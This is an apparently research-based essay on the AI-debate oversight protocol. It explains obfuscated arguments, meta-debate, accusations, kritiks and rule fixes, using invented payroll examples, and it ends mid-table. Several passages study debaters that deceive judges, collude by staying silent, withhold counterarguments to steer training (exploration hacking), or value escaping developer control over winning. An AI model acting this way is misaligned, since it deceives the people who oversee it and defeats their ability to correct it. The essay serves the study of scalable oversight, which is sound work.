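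Barnes and Christiano did not expect RSA-2048 itself to defeat debate. An honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so that failing to find a mistake counts in favour of the honest proof but not of the dishonest one. They were more worried about the physics questions. As far as they could tell, for every question they were studying, a debater could construct a dishonest argument that nobody could distinguish from an honest one.

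They also give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true because logicians treat an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. If A is true, the first assertion is true and the second is false. Exactly one of the two is false either way, and an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then splits each assertion in the same way, which makes four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 assertions is false.

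In an invented version of the payroll debate, Bob falsely claims that his plan is safe. Alice is sure it isn't, because almost every similar plan she saw in training went wrong. Bob asserts that the database installer resets everyone's access rights, and that if it does, the plan is safe. Alice doesn't know what the installer does, so she can say only that one of his assertions must be false. If he splits them into smaller assertions, she is even less able to locate the error.

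The length of Bob's argument doesn't show that he is dishonest, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano show an honest argument about one physics problem that had reached around 30 steps with less than half of it written. The largest disagreement over any of its final steps was between about 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on such steps, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

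An honest debater could defend a long argument by saying that the opponent would have found any mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano accept that this would help if the judge had reason to believe it. But the debater may believe it because of an intuition built up over many examples, and may be unable to turn that intuition into steps the judge can check. Alice's confidence that Bob's plan is unsafe has the same weakness.

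A true accusation then looks like a bluff. Suppose Alice says that one of the 300 steps in Bob's plan is dangerous but that she can't tell which. She would say the same if she were making it up. The manager checks ten steps at random. If one step is dangerous, the manager has a one in thirty chance of picking it. She therefore finds nothing in about 97% of the cases where Alice is right and in all the cases where Alice is wrong. If she first thought there was a 10% chance that Alice was right, finding nothing lowers it only to 9.7%. She could settle the question by reading all 300 steps, but the debate was meant to make that unnecessary.

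*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes the same point about the opponent, who can only guess at random where the false step is. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, which is a good result for a debater who would lose if both sides could see the mistake. Irving and colleagues thought that giving the debaters access to each other's internal workings would expose intentional lies, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because Bob doesn't know where his mistake is either.

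Later protocols, starting with prover-estimator debate in 2025, avoid the problem for arguments that can survive a few errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a claim that counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of them do. If there is no majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If she says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him win by showing that her argument is this fragile.

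A step-by-step defence of Bob's plan would be fragile in the same way, since one dangerous step out of 300 is enough to make the plan unsafe. Under this protocol he couldn't win by vouching for each step, even if the plan were safe. He would need an argument for its safety that still held if he was wrong about a single step.

### Debaters who gain by staying silent

The manager can't weigh an accusation that Alice never makes. Zero-sum rewards give Alice a reason to expose Bob, but a developer can accidentally remove that reason with a rule that sounds sensible.

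In another invented case, Alice notices the missing audit log but finds it hard to explain. If she says nothing, she wins 40% of the time and Bob wins 60%. If she raises it, she wins 36% of the time, Bob wins 34%, and the other 30% of the time the manager gets confused and declares the debate inconclusive. When the debaters split the reward for an inconclusive debate, raising the problem is worth 0.36 + 0.15 = 0.51 to Alice and silence is worth 0.40, so she speaks up. The company then tries to encourage clearer debates by giving neither side anything when the result is inconclusive. Raising the problem is now worth only 0.36, so Alice keeps quiet and the manager never hears about the log.

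Rewarding both debaters whenever the manager likes both plans has a similar effect, because Alice would risk her own reward by making the manager suspicious.

Keeping the official rewards zero-sum doesn't guarantee that the debaters' interests stay opposed. Irving and colleagues imagine a misaligned Alice who hacks the software that runs the debates so that she and Bob both win forever. They answer that Bob could win by pointing out the hack, but he would win only that one debate instead of all of them. Bob has a good reason to report her only if he expects the hack to fail, or if he cares about something other than winning.

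A model might also realise that its developers use debates to train and control it, and it might care more about escaping that control than about any verdict. If a win is worth 1 to it and escape is worth 100, even a 2% chance of escape is worth more than a certain win. Two copies of such a model would have the same preference, and each could work out, without communicating, what the other was likely to do. They would still appear to be opponents, but each would have more to gain from deceiving the judge than from beating the other.

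Training tends to undermine this kind of cooperation. If Bob ever exposes Alice, he wins that debate, and the model becomes more likely to expose its opponent in future. The cooperation can last only if the model avoids trying this. Buhl and colleagues use the term exploration hacking for cases where a model deliberately avoids exploring high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. One of their examples is a debater that withholds certain good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them.

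They would therefore like a guarantee that the model isn't passing up large rewards. With one, a developer wouldn't need to find out what the model was secretly planning, because a debater that kept quiet about a serious flaw would be giving up a reward, and the developer could detect that. Nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee. Buhl and colleagues suggest, for example, holding Alice fixed while training Bob further against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. They also expect developers will need new methods for looking inside the models.

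If debaters did cover for each other, the manager would have to interpret silence differently. Suppose that in 100 of the same 1,000 debates, both debaters are unsafe and have learned to accuse each other only 10% of the time. In the other 900 debates, the losing side still makes a false accusation 90% of the time. The manager now hears 820 accusations, and only 10 of them, or about 1%, are true. Nobody makes an accusation in the remaining 180 debates, and both debaters are unsafe in half of those.

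## How a debate about the question becomes a debate about the debate

When a losing debater makes an accusation, the opponent can reply, and often has good reasons not to return to the subject of the payroll.

### How the subject changes

In another invented version of the payroll debate, Alice hasn't noticed step 112. Bob opens by citing his low price and single weekend. Alice replies that the copying will run past Monday morning. This is the best kind of objection she could raise, because if it were right, the manager could confirm it and Bob couldn't rebut it. But it is wrong, and Bob produces his 40-hour trial to show this. The manager repeats the trial, and Alice now has almost no chance of winning if she keeps arguing about the payroll.

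So she says, "Bob is winning only because he is unsafe. Nobody offers a plan this cheap without hiding something." Even if she is bluffing, this accusation is now more likely to win her the debate than anything she could add about the copying.

Bob could answer by going through his 300 steps, but that would use up his remaining statements, and every step he explained badly would help Alice. If he knows about step 112, he also wants to keep the manager away from the list. Instead, he says, "She lost on the copying time, and now she is trying to frighten you. That is manipulation, and you should worry about the system that does it." He can make this accusation as easily as she made hers, whether or not he is hiding anything.

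The manager has heard two accusations and can't check either. Alice has no more evidence for hers, so she argues that she doesn't need any: "You don't have to work out which of us is manipulating you. Never approve a plan from a system that might be dangerous." Bob answers that the company asked which plan was better and didn't ask anyone to guess at motives. They are now arguing about how the manager should judge the debate. Each proposes the standard under which they would win, and each has to oppose the other's.

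Since Alice's accusation, the debaters have been in a meta-debate, in which the judge has to decide claims about the debate itself. The payroll debate began with a claim that the manager could check with a clock. It moved on to what Alice was trying to do, and then to what a judge ought to care about, which no measurement can settle. Debate is supposed to move in the other direction, towards something the judge can test, as in the prime-counting example. A rule called recursion narrows the debate to one disputed part of the previous round.

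Beth Barnes saw a milder form of this in her experiments with human debaters. She told AXRP host Daniel Filan that debaters who could write whatever they liked could avoid having a flaw in their argument examined by claiming that the real problem was in the other side's argument, or by pretending that the criticism had been about something else. She doesn't think a more attentive judge would solve this. Someone who hears two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake can follow every word and still not know which alleged mistake to look into.

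The original proposal also gives debaters a reason to argue about conduct. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish a debater whose misleading behaviour the other exposes, even if the verdict then leaves the original question unanswered. This rule makes lying riskier, but it also means either Alice or Bob can win without being right about the payroll, and each can cite the rule against the other.

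### What a free appeal does to accuracy

A small invented model shows how much harm this could do. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The judge first rules on the question and is right 85% of the time. The loser may then appeal, without penalty, by claiming that the win was unsafe. The judge hears both sides on that claim and makes a second ruling, which decides who gets the reward. Appeals are harder to judge, so the second ruling is right only 60% of the time.

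The loser always appeals, because accepting the verdict gains them nothing and an appeal might succeed. A debater who deserved to lose has a 40% chance of winning on appeal, and one who deserved to win has a 60% chance. The judge therefore can't tell from an appeal whether the original verdict was right.

In 1,000 debates, the judge's first ruling is right 850 times. The appeals overturn 340 of those correct verdicts and correct 90 of the 150 wrong ones, which leaves 600 correct results:

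0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.60.

The accuracy of the first ruling doesn't affect the final accuracy, which would be 60% whether the first ruling was right 99% or 50% of the time. Training therefore rewards debaters only for how they argue the appeal, not for how well they argue about the question.

In this model, exactly one side has the right answer, and an appeal is decided correctly if that side ends up winning. This leaves out the possibility that a debater is both unsafe and right. The model also allows only one appeal, and the judge is equally reliable on it whether the first verdict was right or wrong. If the loser of the appeal could appeal again on the same terms, the final accuracy would be that of the last ruling, so it would fall further if each round were harder to judge than the one before.

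Accuracy improves if the second ruling replaces the first in only a share *w* of cases, chosen at random. It is then 0.85 − 0.25*w*, which is 80% if *w* is one fifth and 72.5% if *w* is one half. The loser still appeals every time, because appealing gives it some chance of reversing the verdict.

Appeals reduce accuracy here because the less reliable second ruling decides the outcome. A judge who knew all these figures could hear every appeal without losing any accuracy if she always let the first verdict stand. The two rulings disagree in 430 of the 1,000 debates, and the first is right in 340 of those, or 79%. By keeping the first verdict every time, she would be right in 85% of all debates.

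Appeals can improve accuracy if the judge is strict about them. Suppose the manager reverses a verdict only when the loser shows her something like step 112, and she therefore overturns 40% of wrong verdicts but only 4% of right ones. If her first rulings are right 85% of the time, then in 1,000 cases she corrects 60 verdicts and spoils 34, which raises her accuracy to 87.6%. At that starting accuracy, appeals help only if she overturns wrong verdicts at more than 5.7 times the rate of right ones.

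But Alice can reply that if Bob has manipulated the manager, the manager's first ruling in this debate was not 85% reliable, whatever her record in other debates. By accusing Bob of manipulation, Alice is asking the manager to stop trusting a verdict that she would otherwise have good reason to keep.

### Checking whether the judge's opinion settles

Irving and colleagues propose a way to detect debates that never settle. By the last statement, further argument should no longer sway the judge. They write that the model is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end. A developer can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

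In the payroll debate, the manager might be 70% confident after Bob's opening that he should win, 45% after Alice's objection about the copying and 95% after the trial. These swings are fine because she is learning about the plan. Alice's accusation then lowers her confidence to 80%, Bob's counter-accusation raises it to 90%, Alice's proposed standard lowers it to 65%, and Bob's reply raises it to 85%. These figures are invented, but a record like this would fail the test. Bob's last reply raised her confidence by 20 points, although neither debater had said anything new about the payroll since the trial.

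The test would also catch the free appeal, which changes the winner in 43% of debates. But a steady opinion doesn't show that the debate worked. If Bob had persuaded the manager early to ignore all warnings, her opinion would have settled quickly. A developer could learn more by asking her separately which plan is better and who should win. If her view of the plans stays the same while her choice of winner keeps changing, the debaters are no longer arguing about the plans.

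### Collman's question-ignoring argument

The alignment researcher Joe Collman thinks capable debaters would abandon the question even if neither accused the other of anything. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, he argues that a judge who cares about consequences is always answering the implicit question "Which decision would be best for the world according to my values?" If the stakes are high enough, the judge will base the decision on that question and disregard the instructions.

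Collman gives the example of a debate about the question "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4." Bob instead describes something people could do immediately to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) and argues convincingly that rewarding his answer would be best for the world. Collman expects Bob to win.

The judge could vote for Alice and still use Bob's information, which is already in the transcript. Bob's argument therefore depends on how the verdict affects training. A verdict for him makes the system more likely to volunteer valuable information in future, while a verdict for Alice makes it more likely to do arithmetic. Bob could also have said "4" and then added his advice. But if answers have a maximum length, the arithmetic takes up space he could use for something more valuable, so the best answer has little to do with the question.

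Collman is more than 99% confident that this is an issue for optimal play with human judges who care about consequences. He is 70% confident that it matters in practice, meaning that he hasn't overlooked a trivial fix and that the problem can't safely be ignored. He expects the system to change gradually, first clarifying and extending questions, then adding to its answers, and finally ignoring what it was asked. This could begin soon after the system becomes better than its users at choosing the most useful next question. Developers could then no longer guide training by changing the questions, or protect themselves by asking only questions on which they expect honest answers to win.

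One objection is that the judge can ask Bob tomorrow about anything important he knows, so there is no need to teach the system to ignore questions. Collman replies that delay causes large losses. He roughly estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about two stars per second permanently out of reach, and he thinks the expected loss from existential risk is far larger. A capable debater could make this argument, and Collman thinks it would be true. The judge might still believe that following the rules is the best way to get a safe system, but that is hardly a reason to prefer "4" to a suggestion for making the debate protocol safer.

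He takes the worry that breaking the rules would damage training more seriously. He finds it plausible, but thinks it is a better argument for following the rules some of the time than for always following them. Bob could also say that the system needs practice at answering important questions directly, and that this question isn't important.

Collman doesn't find the possible fixes very promising. Developers could discard every answer that a human judges and keep only the training signal, but that wouldn't answer Bob's argument, which was about the training signal. They could choose a judge who believes in following rules whatever the consequences, but a debater might talk that judge out of it, and Collman wouldn't want a system built on such inflexible values. Limiting debaters to yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers seems to him to remove the problem in practice, but it would make the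 system much less useful, and unsafe when the only safe answer is that the question rests on a misunderstanding.

Collman also considers adding an advocate whose only job is to persuade the judge to follow the rules. Someone would have to train the advocate, probably using human judgements that raise the same problem. If there were a persuasive argument for following the rules, Alice would already be using it to beat Bob, so optimal debaters would expect this and answer the question. If they ignore the question, it is because no such argument is likely to work. An advocate might still succeed 30% of the time in some cases, so Collman thinks it could occasionally save a debate but would be unreliable.

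A commenter under the post argued that if it is bad for judges to reward answers that ignore the question, a rational judge would know this and not do it. The problem must then come from judges who are irrational or whom a debater has manipulated. Collman agreed that it is a problem only where manipulation is possible, but said that manipulation is always possible. Because ignoring the question is sometimes right, even a good system may do it, so a judge can't assume that a system that does is misaligned. A judge may also think that ignoring questions is bad in general and still believe that the present case is an exception.

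Another commenter doubted that optimal debaters would offer useful plans, and expected something closer to hacking the judge's brain. Collman replied that his argument describes what happens even if debate works and the judge believes only true statements. He imagined people in a burning building asking when to have lunch. One debater says there is a fire, and the other suggests one o'clock. Few judges would choose one o'clock, and Collman wouldn't want a judge who did to have much influence.

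The argument is strong when answers are free-form and debaters are far more capable than today's. It matters less for the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, where an AI judge only had to decide whether a solution was correct. But Irving and colleagues suggested instructing the judge to reward "the most useful true thing", which makes Bob's task easier. The judge could vote for him without breaking any rule, because his advice on existential risk is more useful than "4".

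Barnes had reached a similar view. She told Filan that debates tend to drift towards the consequences of the verdict, because the debaters are trying to get a person to choose one action over another. She doubted that rules could or should prevent this, since people will also want to ask what they ought to do. She worried more that judges could be persuaded to stop following the rules, because everything else in the protocol depends on judges following them. In a deliberately silly example she had discussed with the researcher Evan Hubinger, a debater tells the judge that they will suffer horribly unless they pick its answer.

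### When rewarding the opponent is said to be dangerous

Bob's argument in the arithmetic debate is a meta-level claim about the effects of the verdict. A safety accusation is a claim about the opponent, and Bob doesn't say that Alice is dangerous, or even that she is wrong. A debater can easily combine the two kinds of claim, as in this invented speech: "Even if Bob's plan is better, don't reward him. You would be training a system that hides things from you, and next time it may be running a hospital."

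Alice can now win by persuading the manager that Bob might be unsafe and that the harm would be very large, without showing that he is unsafe. Bob's plan saves $400,000. If Alice claims a 1% chance that rewarding him will lead to $100 million in harm, the expected loss is $1 million. A manager who accepts both numbers should rule for Alice despite being 99% sure that no harm will follow. But Alice made up the numbers, and the manager can't use anything in the transcript to correct them.

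The combined claim also avoids a weakness of accusations about aims. Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, so an accusation about one's aims counts against both. But the manager's verdict can reinforce either Bob's behaviour or Alice's in that model, so it matters which of them the manager rewards.

Bob can likewise argue that rewarding Alice would teach the model to raise false alarms until nobody listened to a real one, and he can put the damage at $200 million. Both describe real effects of training but exaggerate them, because one verdict among many thousands changes a model very little. Alice could reply that the manager will face the same choice in every other debate and should decide how to rule in all of them. The manager still has to move the payroll, but Alice and Bob are now arguing about a policy for judging debates.

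Multiple-choice answers would not prevent a debate about the debate. If the only possible answers were "Alice's plan" and "Bob's plan," Bob couldn't offer advice on existential risk as his answer, but Alice could still argue that choosing Bob's plan would reward a dangerous system.

### Theory arguments and kritiks in policy debate

Barnes compared this drift with what happens in policy debate, a competitive form of debate in American high schools and universities. She recalled a team arguing that the judge should favour its answer because doing so would make policy debate more fun, which would be good for students.

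In policy debate, the affirmative team proposes a plan under a set topic, called the resolution, and the negative team opposes it. The teams imagine that the plan would be carried out, a convention called fiat, and argue about whether that would be good. The judge then votes for one team.

Teams can also win on theory arguments, which are claims about the rules of the round. In a topicality argument, for example, the negative team says the plan falls outside the resolution, and it can win on this without showing that the plan is bad. Teams may also challenge the ethics of how their opponents used evidence. Roger Solt, a debate writer quoted in William Bennett's *An Introduction to the "Kritik"* (1996), named topicality and evidence ethics as the two best-known issues unrelated to policy on which judges already voted.

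A kritik goes further and attacks the assumptions, language or values behind the other team's case. Bennett dates its arrival in policy debate to 1991, while a paper in the *Proceedings of the Tokyo Conference on Argumentation, Volume 6* (2021) puts it in the 1980s. In one of Bennett's examples, a team warns that rejecting its plan could lead to nuclear war. Its opponents reply that debaters talk about nuclear war so much that people are becoming numb to it, which makes war more likely. *Introduction to Kritiks 2016* (2016), from the national federation of high school associations (NFHS), also lists kritiks that accuse the other team of using offensive language or making racist or sexist assumptions.

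Supporters of kritiks say judges should decide them before anything else. They argue that the government won't adopt the plan whichever team wins, but what people say in the room has real effects. Ethos Debate's *Beneath the Surface a Brief Look at the Kritik* uses this argument to defend ignoring the plan. Bennett adds that some teams offer no alternative to what they attack and hope to win partly through the judge's urge to punish.

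The same argument could apply to AI debates held only for training. Perhaps nobody intends to carry out the plan, and the verdict mainly affects the model. A debater could then accurately say that the judge should care more about what the verdict encourages than about the plan. That claim is much less accurate when a company is going to use the winning plan.

The advice to teams facing a kritik follows the same course as the payroll debate. Bennett tells them to defend policy as the proper subject, to argue that kritiks shouldn't decide rounds, to answer the particular criticism, and to "kritik the kritik", for instance by attacking the language their opponents used to present it. *Advanced Debate Skills*, a set of coaching notes, describes a reply called "framework", in which a team argues about what the judge's vote is for, such as choosing the best policy or rejecting something like racism.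 Critics complained that this could go on forever, since a team can challenge the assumption behind any challenge. According to Bennett, defenders answered that the first few steps are worthwhile because they teach students that everything is debatable.

Kritiks became common. A former college debater who started in 1999 writes in the University of Georgia's *Contemporary Critical Debate* that they went "from marginality to ubiquity". Maya Bodnick, a former debater who opposes kritiks, watched the available recordings of semifinals and finals at the Tournament of Champions, a leading high school competition, from 2015 to 2023. She reports in Slow Boring's *How critical theory is radicalizing high school debate* that about two thirds of the policy rounds featured critical theory, the kind of social criticism that most kritiks draw on. Her count covers only the top rounds, and she says that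 local leagues have fewer such arguments.

Bodnick thinks judging kept the practice going. Debaters who won with kritiks became judges and coaches who liked them, so the next students learned to use them too. Even debaters who disliked kritiks had to prepare for them, and some judges wouldn't accept a defence of capitalism as an answer to a Marxist kritik. One debater told her he lost a round at the Tournament of Champions to a kritik based on personal attacks against him.

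Defenders of kritiks have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. A plan can rest on a false assumption, and its opponents should be allowed to say so. One kritik in the NFHS material is that treating China as a threat helps to make it one. If so, that is a consequence of the policy and bears directly on whether to adopt it. Bennett also argues that kritiks make students examine their values and language, and the paper in the Tokyo proceedings defends them as educational. Rounds without kritiks were not necessarily good at finding the truth either. A former debater commented under Bodnick's article that teams used to compete to show, through far-fetched chains of events ending in nuclear war, that the other side's position would kill more people.

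The educational defence doesn't apply to AI debate, however. Students can learn from a round that never settles whether the plan was good, but a developer who trains a model on the verdict needs the verdict to reflect which answer is correct.

Judges could also discourage kritiks. In 2019, the National Parliamentary Debate League, which runs a different form of debate, elected board members who opposed critical theory arguments. The new members chose national championship judges who wouldn't vote for those arguments. According to Bodnick, kritiks then became less common in that form of debate, though debaters still had to know how to answer them.

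## Rules that limit or channel claims about the debate

The parliamentary league made kritiks rarer by choosing judges who wouldn't vote for them. A developer who trains AI debaters can also change what the judge considers, what the debaters may argue about next, and the penalty for making an accusation. Banning all claims about the debate would be simplest, but then Alice couldn't tell the payroll manager that Bob had made up a deadline. Most of the proposed rules therefore try to allow some claims about the debate and exclude others.

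### Punishing misleading conduct

The rule that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent exposes it, suits training better than it suits answering questions. Suppose the manager phones the vendor, learns that support doesn't end on 1 March, and rules against Bob. His plan may still have been the better one, so the company shouldn't choose a plan on the basis of that verdict. But the verdict is useful in training. Say that Bob would win 60% of the time without the lie and 70% of the time with it if nobody notices. If the manager merely disregards a lie she has caught, lying never costs him anything. If she rules against him for it, lying stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure passes one in seven. (These numbers are invented.)

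Another of their rules makes exposure easier by requiring a debater to refute only one of the opponent's arguments. Competitive debaters are penalized for every argument they leave unanswered, but a short AI debate can stand in for a much larger argument only if each side may directly attack the weakest point. Irving and colleagues expected judges to find this unnatural. If Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the powerful one.

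The instruction to punish misleading conduct allows debaters to accuse each other of arguing unsafely. Alice doesn't need this instruction to attack step 112, because that step is part of the plan. The instruction shouldn't allow her claims about Bob's aims, since she hasn't exposed any conduct. In practice, she can present a claim about his aims as one about his conduct by saying that he is concealing what he wants.

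The rule can also reward petty accusations. If Bob says "40 hours" and the trial took 40 hours and 20 minutes, Alice can call that deception, and one successful charge wins her the whole debate. She may do better by searching his speeches for slips than by comparing the plans. For arguments that combine several pieces of weak evidence, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. Under this approach, Bob could say "about 40 hours" without giving Alice grounds for a charge of deception.

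They also allow a debater to claim that the question can't be settled in the time available, but the debater has to win an argument for that claim. Otherwise debaters could avoid any hard debate by pleading ignorance. In their example, Alice says that a board game won't be resolved within 100 moves. She and Bob then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If he wins within 100 moves, she was wrong. The judge can test this claim about the debate by watching the game, but Alice has no similar test to offer for claims about Bob's aims.

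### Deciding only the last claim

In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tried out debate rules on people. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. In one puzzle, the judge had to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target that high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, which a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't show.

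Free-text debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Barnes told Filan that dishonest debaters evaded criticism. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also divide the problem in a misleading way and then fill in the parts with true statements. The honest debater ended up attacking that framework and never got to explain the physics.

The researchers replaced free-text debate with a recursive format. Both debaters simultaneously state an answer and the claims that support it, then object to each other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. When no objections are left or the rounds run out, the judge decides who won the final round, and that debater wins the whole debate. In one example, the dishonest debater says there are 9 primes up to 20 and the honest one says 8. They next debate the number of primes up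 to 10 (5 and 4, respectively) and then the number between 5 and 10 (2 and 1), which the judge can count. The dishonest debater used "between" in two senses to count 5 twice, and the researchers added cross-examination to catch such shifts.

A judge who rules on one small claim in this way is judging locally. Irving and colleagues considered the extreme case of a 100-statement debate in which the judge can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory this is enough, but they suspected that people would judge less well under this restriction.

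Local judging lets the manager ignore many accusations. If Alice breaks off an argument about copying times to call Bob a manipulator, her remark has no bearing on the claim in the final round. But local judging also excludes some true accusations. If Bob talked about the price for four speeches so that nobody would read step 112, no single exchange would show that he did so to distract.

Alice can also object to Bob's honesty and try to make that the subject of the next round. If she succeeds, the payroll no longer counts. In an exchange with another researcher in July 2020, Christiano confirmed that under the 2019 rules the judge ignored the original disagreement once the debate had moved to a narrower one. He was then working on rules that sent the debaters back to the original question afterwards, so that a debater who had taken an untenable position on it would eventually be penalized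 for it.

Barnes and Christiano also revised their rules so that a debater must give up a small part of its score to choose the next claim. They had found that a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever it had the choice, so that the debate never ended. Under the new rule, if neither debater is willing to give up the score, the debate ends, and if both are, one of them gets the choice at random. This prevents endless rounds about Bob's aims, but a debater who expects to lose anyway will readily give up a little of its score for one.

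### Assuming that one debater is honest

The researchers told the 2019 judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and never misled anyone. A judge who follows this instruction rules against a debater as soon as she finds convincing evidence that it lied, and believes any claim that both debaters accept. Looking for a lie is much easier than weighing two whole cases.

The researchers acknowledged that the assumption is obviously false in some debates, but argued that this doesn't matter at equilibrium. Suppose that judges who make the assumption prefer an honest debater to any kind of dishonest one more than half the time. Then nobody can gain by lying against an honest opponent, so two honest debaters have no reason to change. The judge may rule badly between two liars, but such debates don't happen at this equilibrium.

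They do happen during training, though. In an invented population, 90% of debaters are clumsy liars, 5% are honest and 5% are skilled accusers, who also lie but are good at exposing other debaters' lies. Honest debaters beat either kind of liar 55% of the time. Accusers beat clumsy liars 90% of the time, because a judge who has caught one debater lying assumes that the other is honest. Overall, honest debaters win about 55% of the time and accusers about 86%, so training mostly produces accusers. Honest debaters do better than accusers only once clumsy liars make up less than one in eight debaters. The OpenAI researchers had a related worry that if judges reward complete honesty but don't reliably reward being somewhat less dishonest, a model may never become honest through small improvements.

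The assumption that one debater must be honest also requires the manager to believe a serious unsupported accusation because a minor one was true. Suppose Alice accuses Bob of inventing the deadline, and the manager finds out that he did. Under the assumption, Alice must be the honest one, so the manager should also believe her when she says that Bob intends to tamper with the payroll, even though she may have made that up. And if both debaters say that step 112 is harmless, the manager has to accept it, although two copies of one model could easily make the same mistake or have the same reason to lie.

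### A question about the round itself

Recursion requires Alice to object to a particular claim, but sometimes every claim is true. Bob says that his plan costs $500,000, that the copying takes 40 hours and that the company can manage without the database for 48 hours. Together, these claims suggest that his plan is better, but Alice can't dispute any of them.

Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of misleading implications. To address it, they added a question to each round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" If Alice thinks that Bob's claims are true but don't support his conclusion, she can make this question the subject of the next round. She might then argue that the price and the timing are not evidence of whether the audit log survives. The researchers called this a meta-debate, and they deliberately built it into the rules.

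The question again allows complaints about emphasis, which local judging excludes. It doesn't directly allow complaints about aims, because what Bob wants isn't part of the round's questions and answers. Alice could still try to argue that a malicious system's answers support nothing, but the manager would have to treat that as a new claim and ask Alice to support it.

However, the new round raises the same kind of question. Alice can say that Bob's defence of his emphasis is itself misleading, and each new round can be about the one before. A limit on the number of rounds stops them, but if they have chosen this question every time, they never reach anything as simple as a count of primes. The judge must then decide who argued better overall, as she already had to in free-text debates. So the rule helps most if Alice can quickly narrow her complaint to step 112, and very little if she only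 feels that Bob's account is too optimistic.

The word "better" causes a further problem. Barnes and Christiano preferred it to "true" because a statement's truth can depend on how one defines its terms. But Collman argued that under optimal play, judges who care about consequences will reward whatever seems best for the world, and a debater could say that the better answer is the one with the better effect on training.

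### What to infer when nobody objects

Even in a well-organised debate, the judge hears many undisputed claims that she can't check. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), the alignment researcher Abram Demski asked how she should treat them. He imagined a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and debaters who have to give the sum of a long list.

The natural instruction is to vote for the answer that seems more likely to be right. If the judge distrusts the debaters, this helps her little, because the transcript consists almost entirely of sums she can't check. Trust causes a different problem in the version Demski had in mind, where the first debater chooses an answer and the second has to choose another. After successful training the first is usually right, so a judge who trusts the system will dismiss the second debater's criticisms as probable lies, and then the first can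 lie without being punished. Demski allowed that moderate trust might work, but he wanted to see an argument for it.

Demski also rejected a rule used by high-school judges because it rewards whoever has the last word. Under that rule, a statement stands unless the other side refutes it, and a refutation stands unless someone refutes that. A more promising rule was that the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false should lose, but this gives debaters a reason to say as little as possible. In Demski's comic dialogue illustrating the problem, the first AI announces that the sum of a list of numbers is 92 and refuses to explain. The second says it is 91, because the two halves of the list add up to 50 and 41. The first ignores these figures, replies that the second speaker is the one who usually has to lie, and wins.

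Christiano replied to Demski's post with an instruction for the judge that depends on how much time remains. If no time is left, she makes her best guess from what she has heard. Otherwise, she assumes that the debater who made an unchallenged statement could have defended it in a debate one round shorter. If the debaters disagree about a statement, they spend the remaining rounds on it.

In a three-round example with invented figures, the list's sixteen numbers add up to 91, but Bob says they add up to 92.

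1. With three rounds left, Alice says that the halves add up to 50 and 41. Bob says 50 and 42, so they move to the second half.
2. With two rounds left, Alice splits 41 into 22 and 19, and Bob splits 42 into 22 and 20. They move to the last four numbers.
3. With one round left, Alice splits 19 into 11 and 8, and Bob splits 20 into 11 and 9. They move to the last two numbers, which are 6 and 2.
4. With no rounds left, the judge adds 6 and 2 and rules for Alice.

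Now suppose Bob behaves like the first AI in the dialogue. He says "92", gives no halves and doesn't dispute Alice's. The judge can reason upwards from what she can check. With no rounds left, she can add two numbers herself. With one round left, she can believe an undisputed sum of four numbers, because an opponent who knew it was wrong could have pointed to the bad pair. With two rounds left, she can believe an undisputed sum of eight for the same reason. The judge therefore accepts Alice's 50 and 41, adds them and rules against Bob.

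This reasoning relies on the opponent being able to find the bad pair. Christiano accepted that the reasoning isn't valid early in training. Even at the end of training, he wrote, the judge knows only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. He said the open research question is what she can infer when two conflicting answers both survive.

Demski also worried about debaters who save an indefensible statement until nobody can reply. He suggested ending debates at random, but Christiano thought debate wouldn't work that way. Christiano's judge gives little credit to a late statement unless she finds it evident herself. In the water plant debate, Alice made her accusation in her last statement, so this judge would give it hardly any weight, even if it were true.

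Making the accusation earlier doesn't help much. When debaters dispute a sum, each round narrows the dispute until the judge can do the remaining addition herself, but a claim about Bob's aims doesn't get easier to check in this way. Alice can support it by saying that he put step 112 in the plan deliberately, and the manager then has to guess what he intended. After three rounds the manager is still guessing, so she has nothing she can check and use to judge the original accusation.

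### Making failed accusations expensive

A developer could also penalise accusations that the judge rejects. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let a debater who loses after a failed accusation receive −*c*. If the judge upholds the accusation with probability *p*, making it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. A debater who would otherwise certainly lose should therefore accuse when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

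Suppose that judges uphold 40% of true accusations and 30% of false ones. These rates are invented, like everything else in the table.

| Penalty *c* | Chance of success needed | Average gain from a true accusation | Average gain from a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
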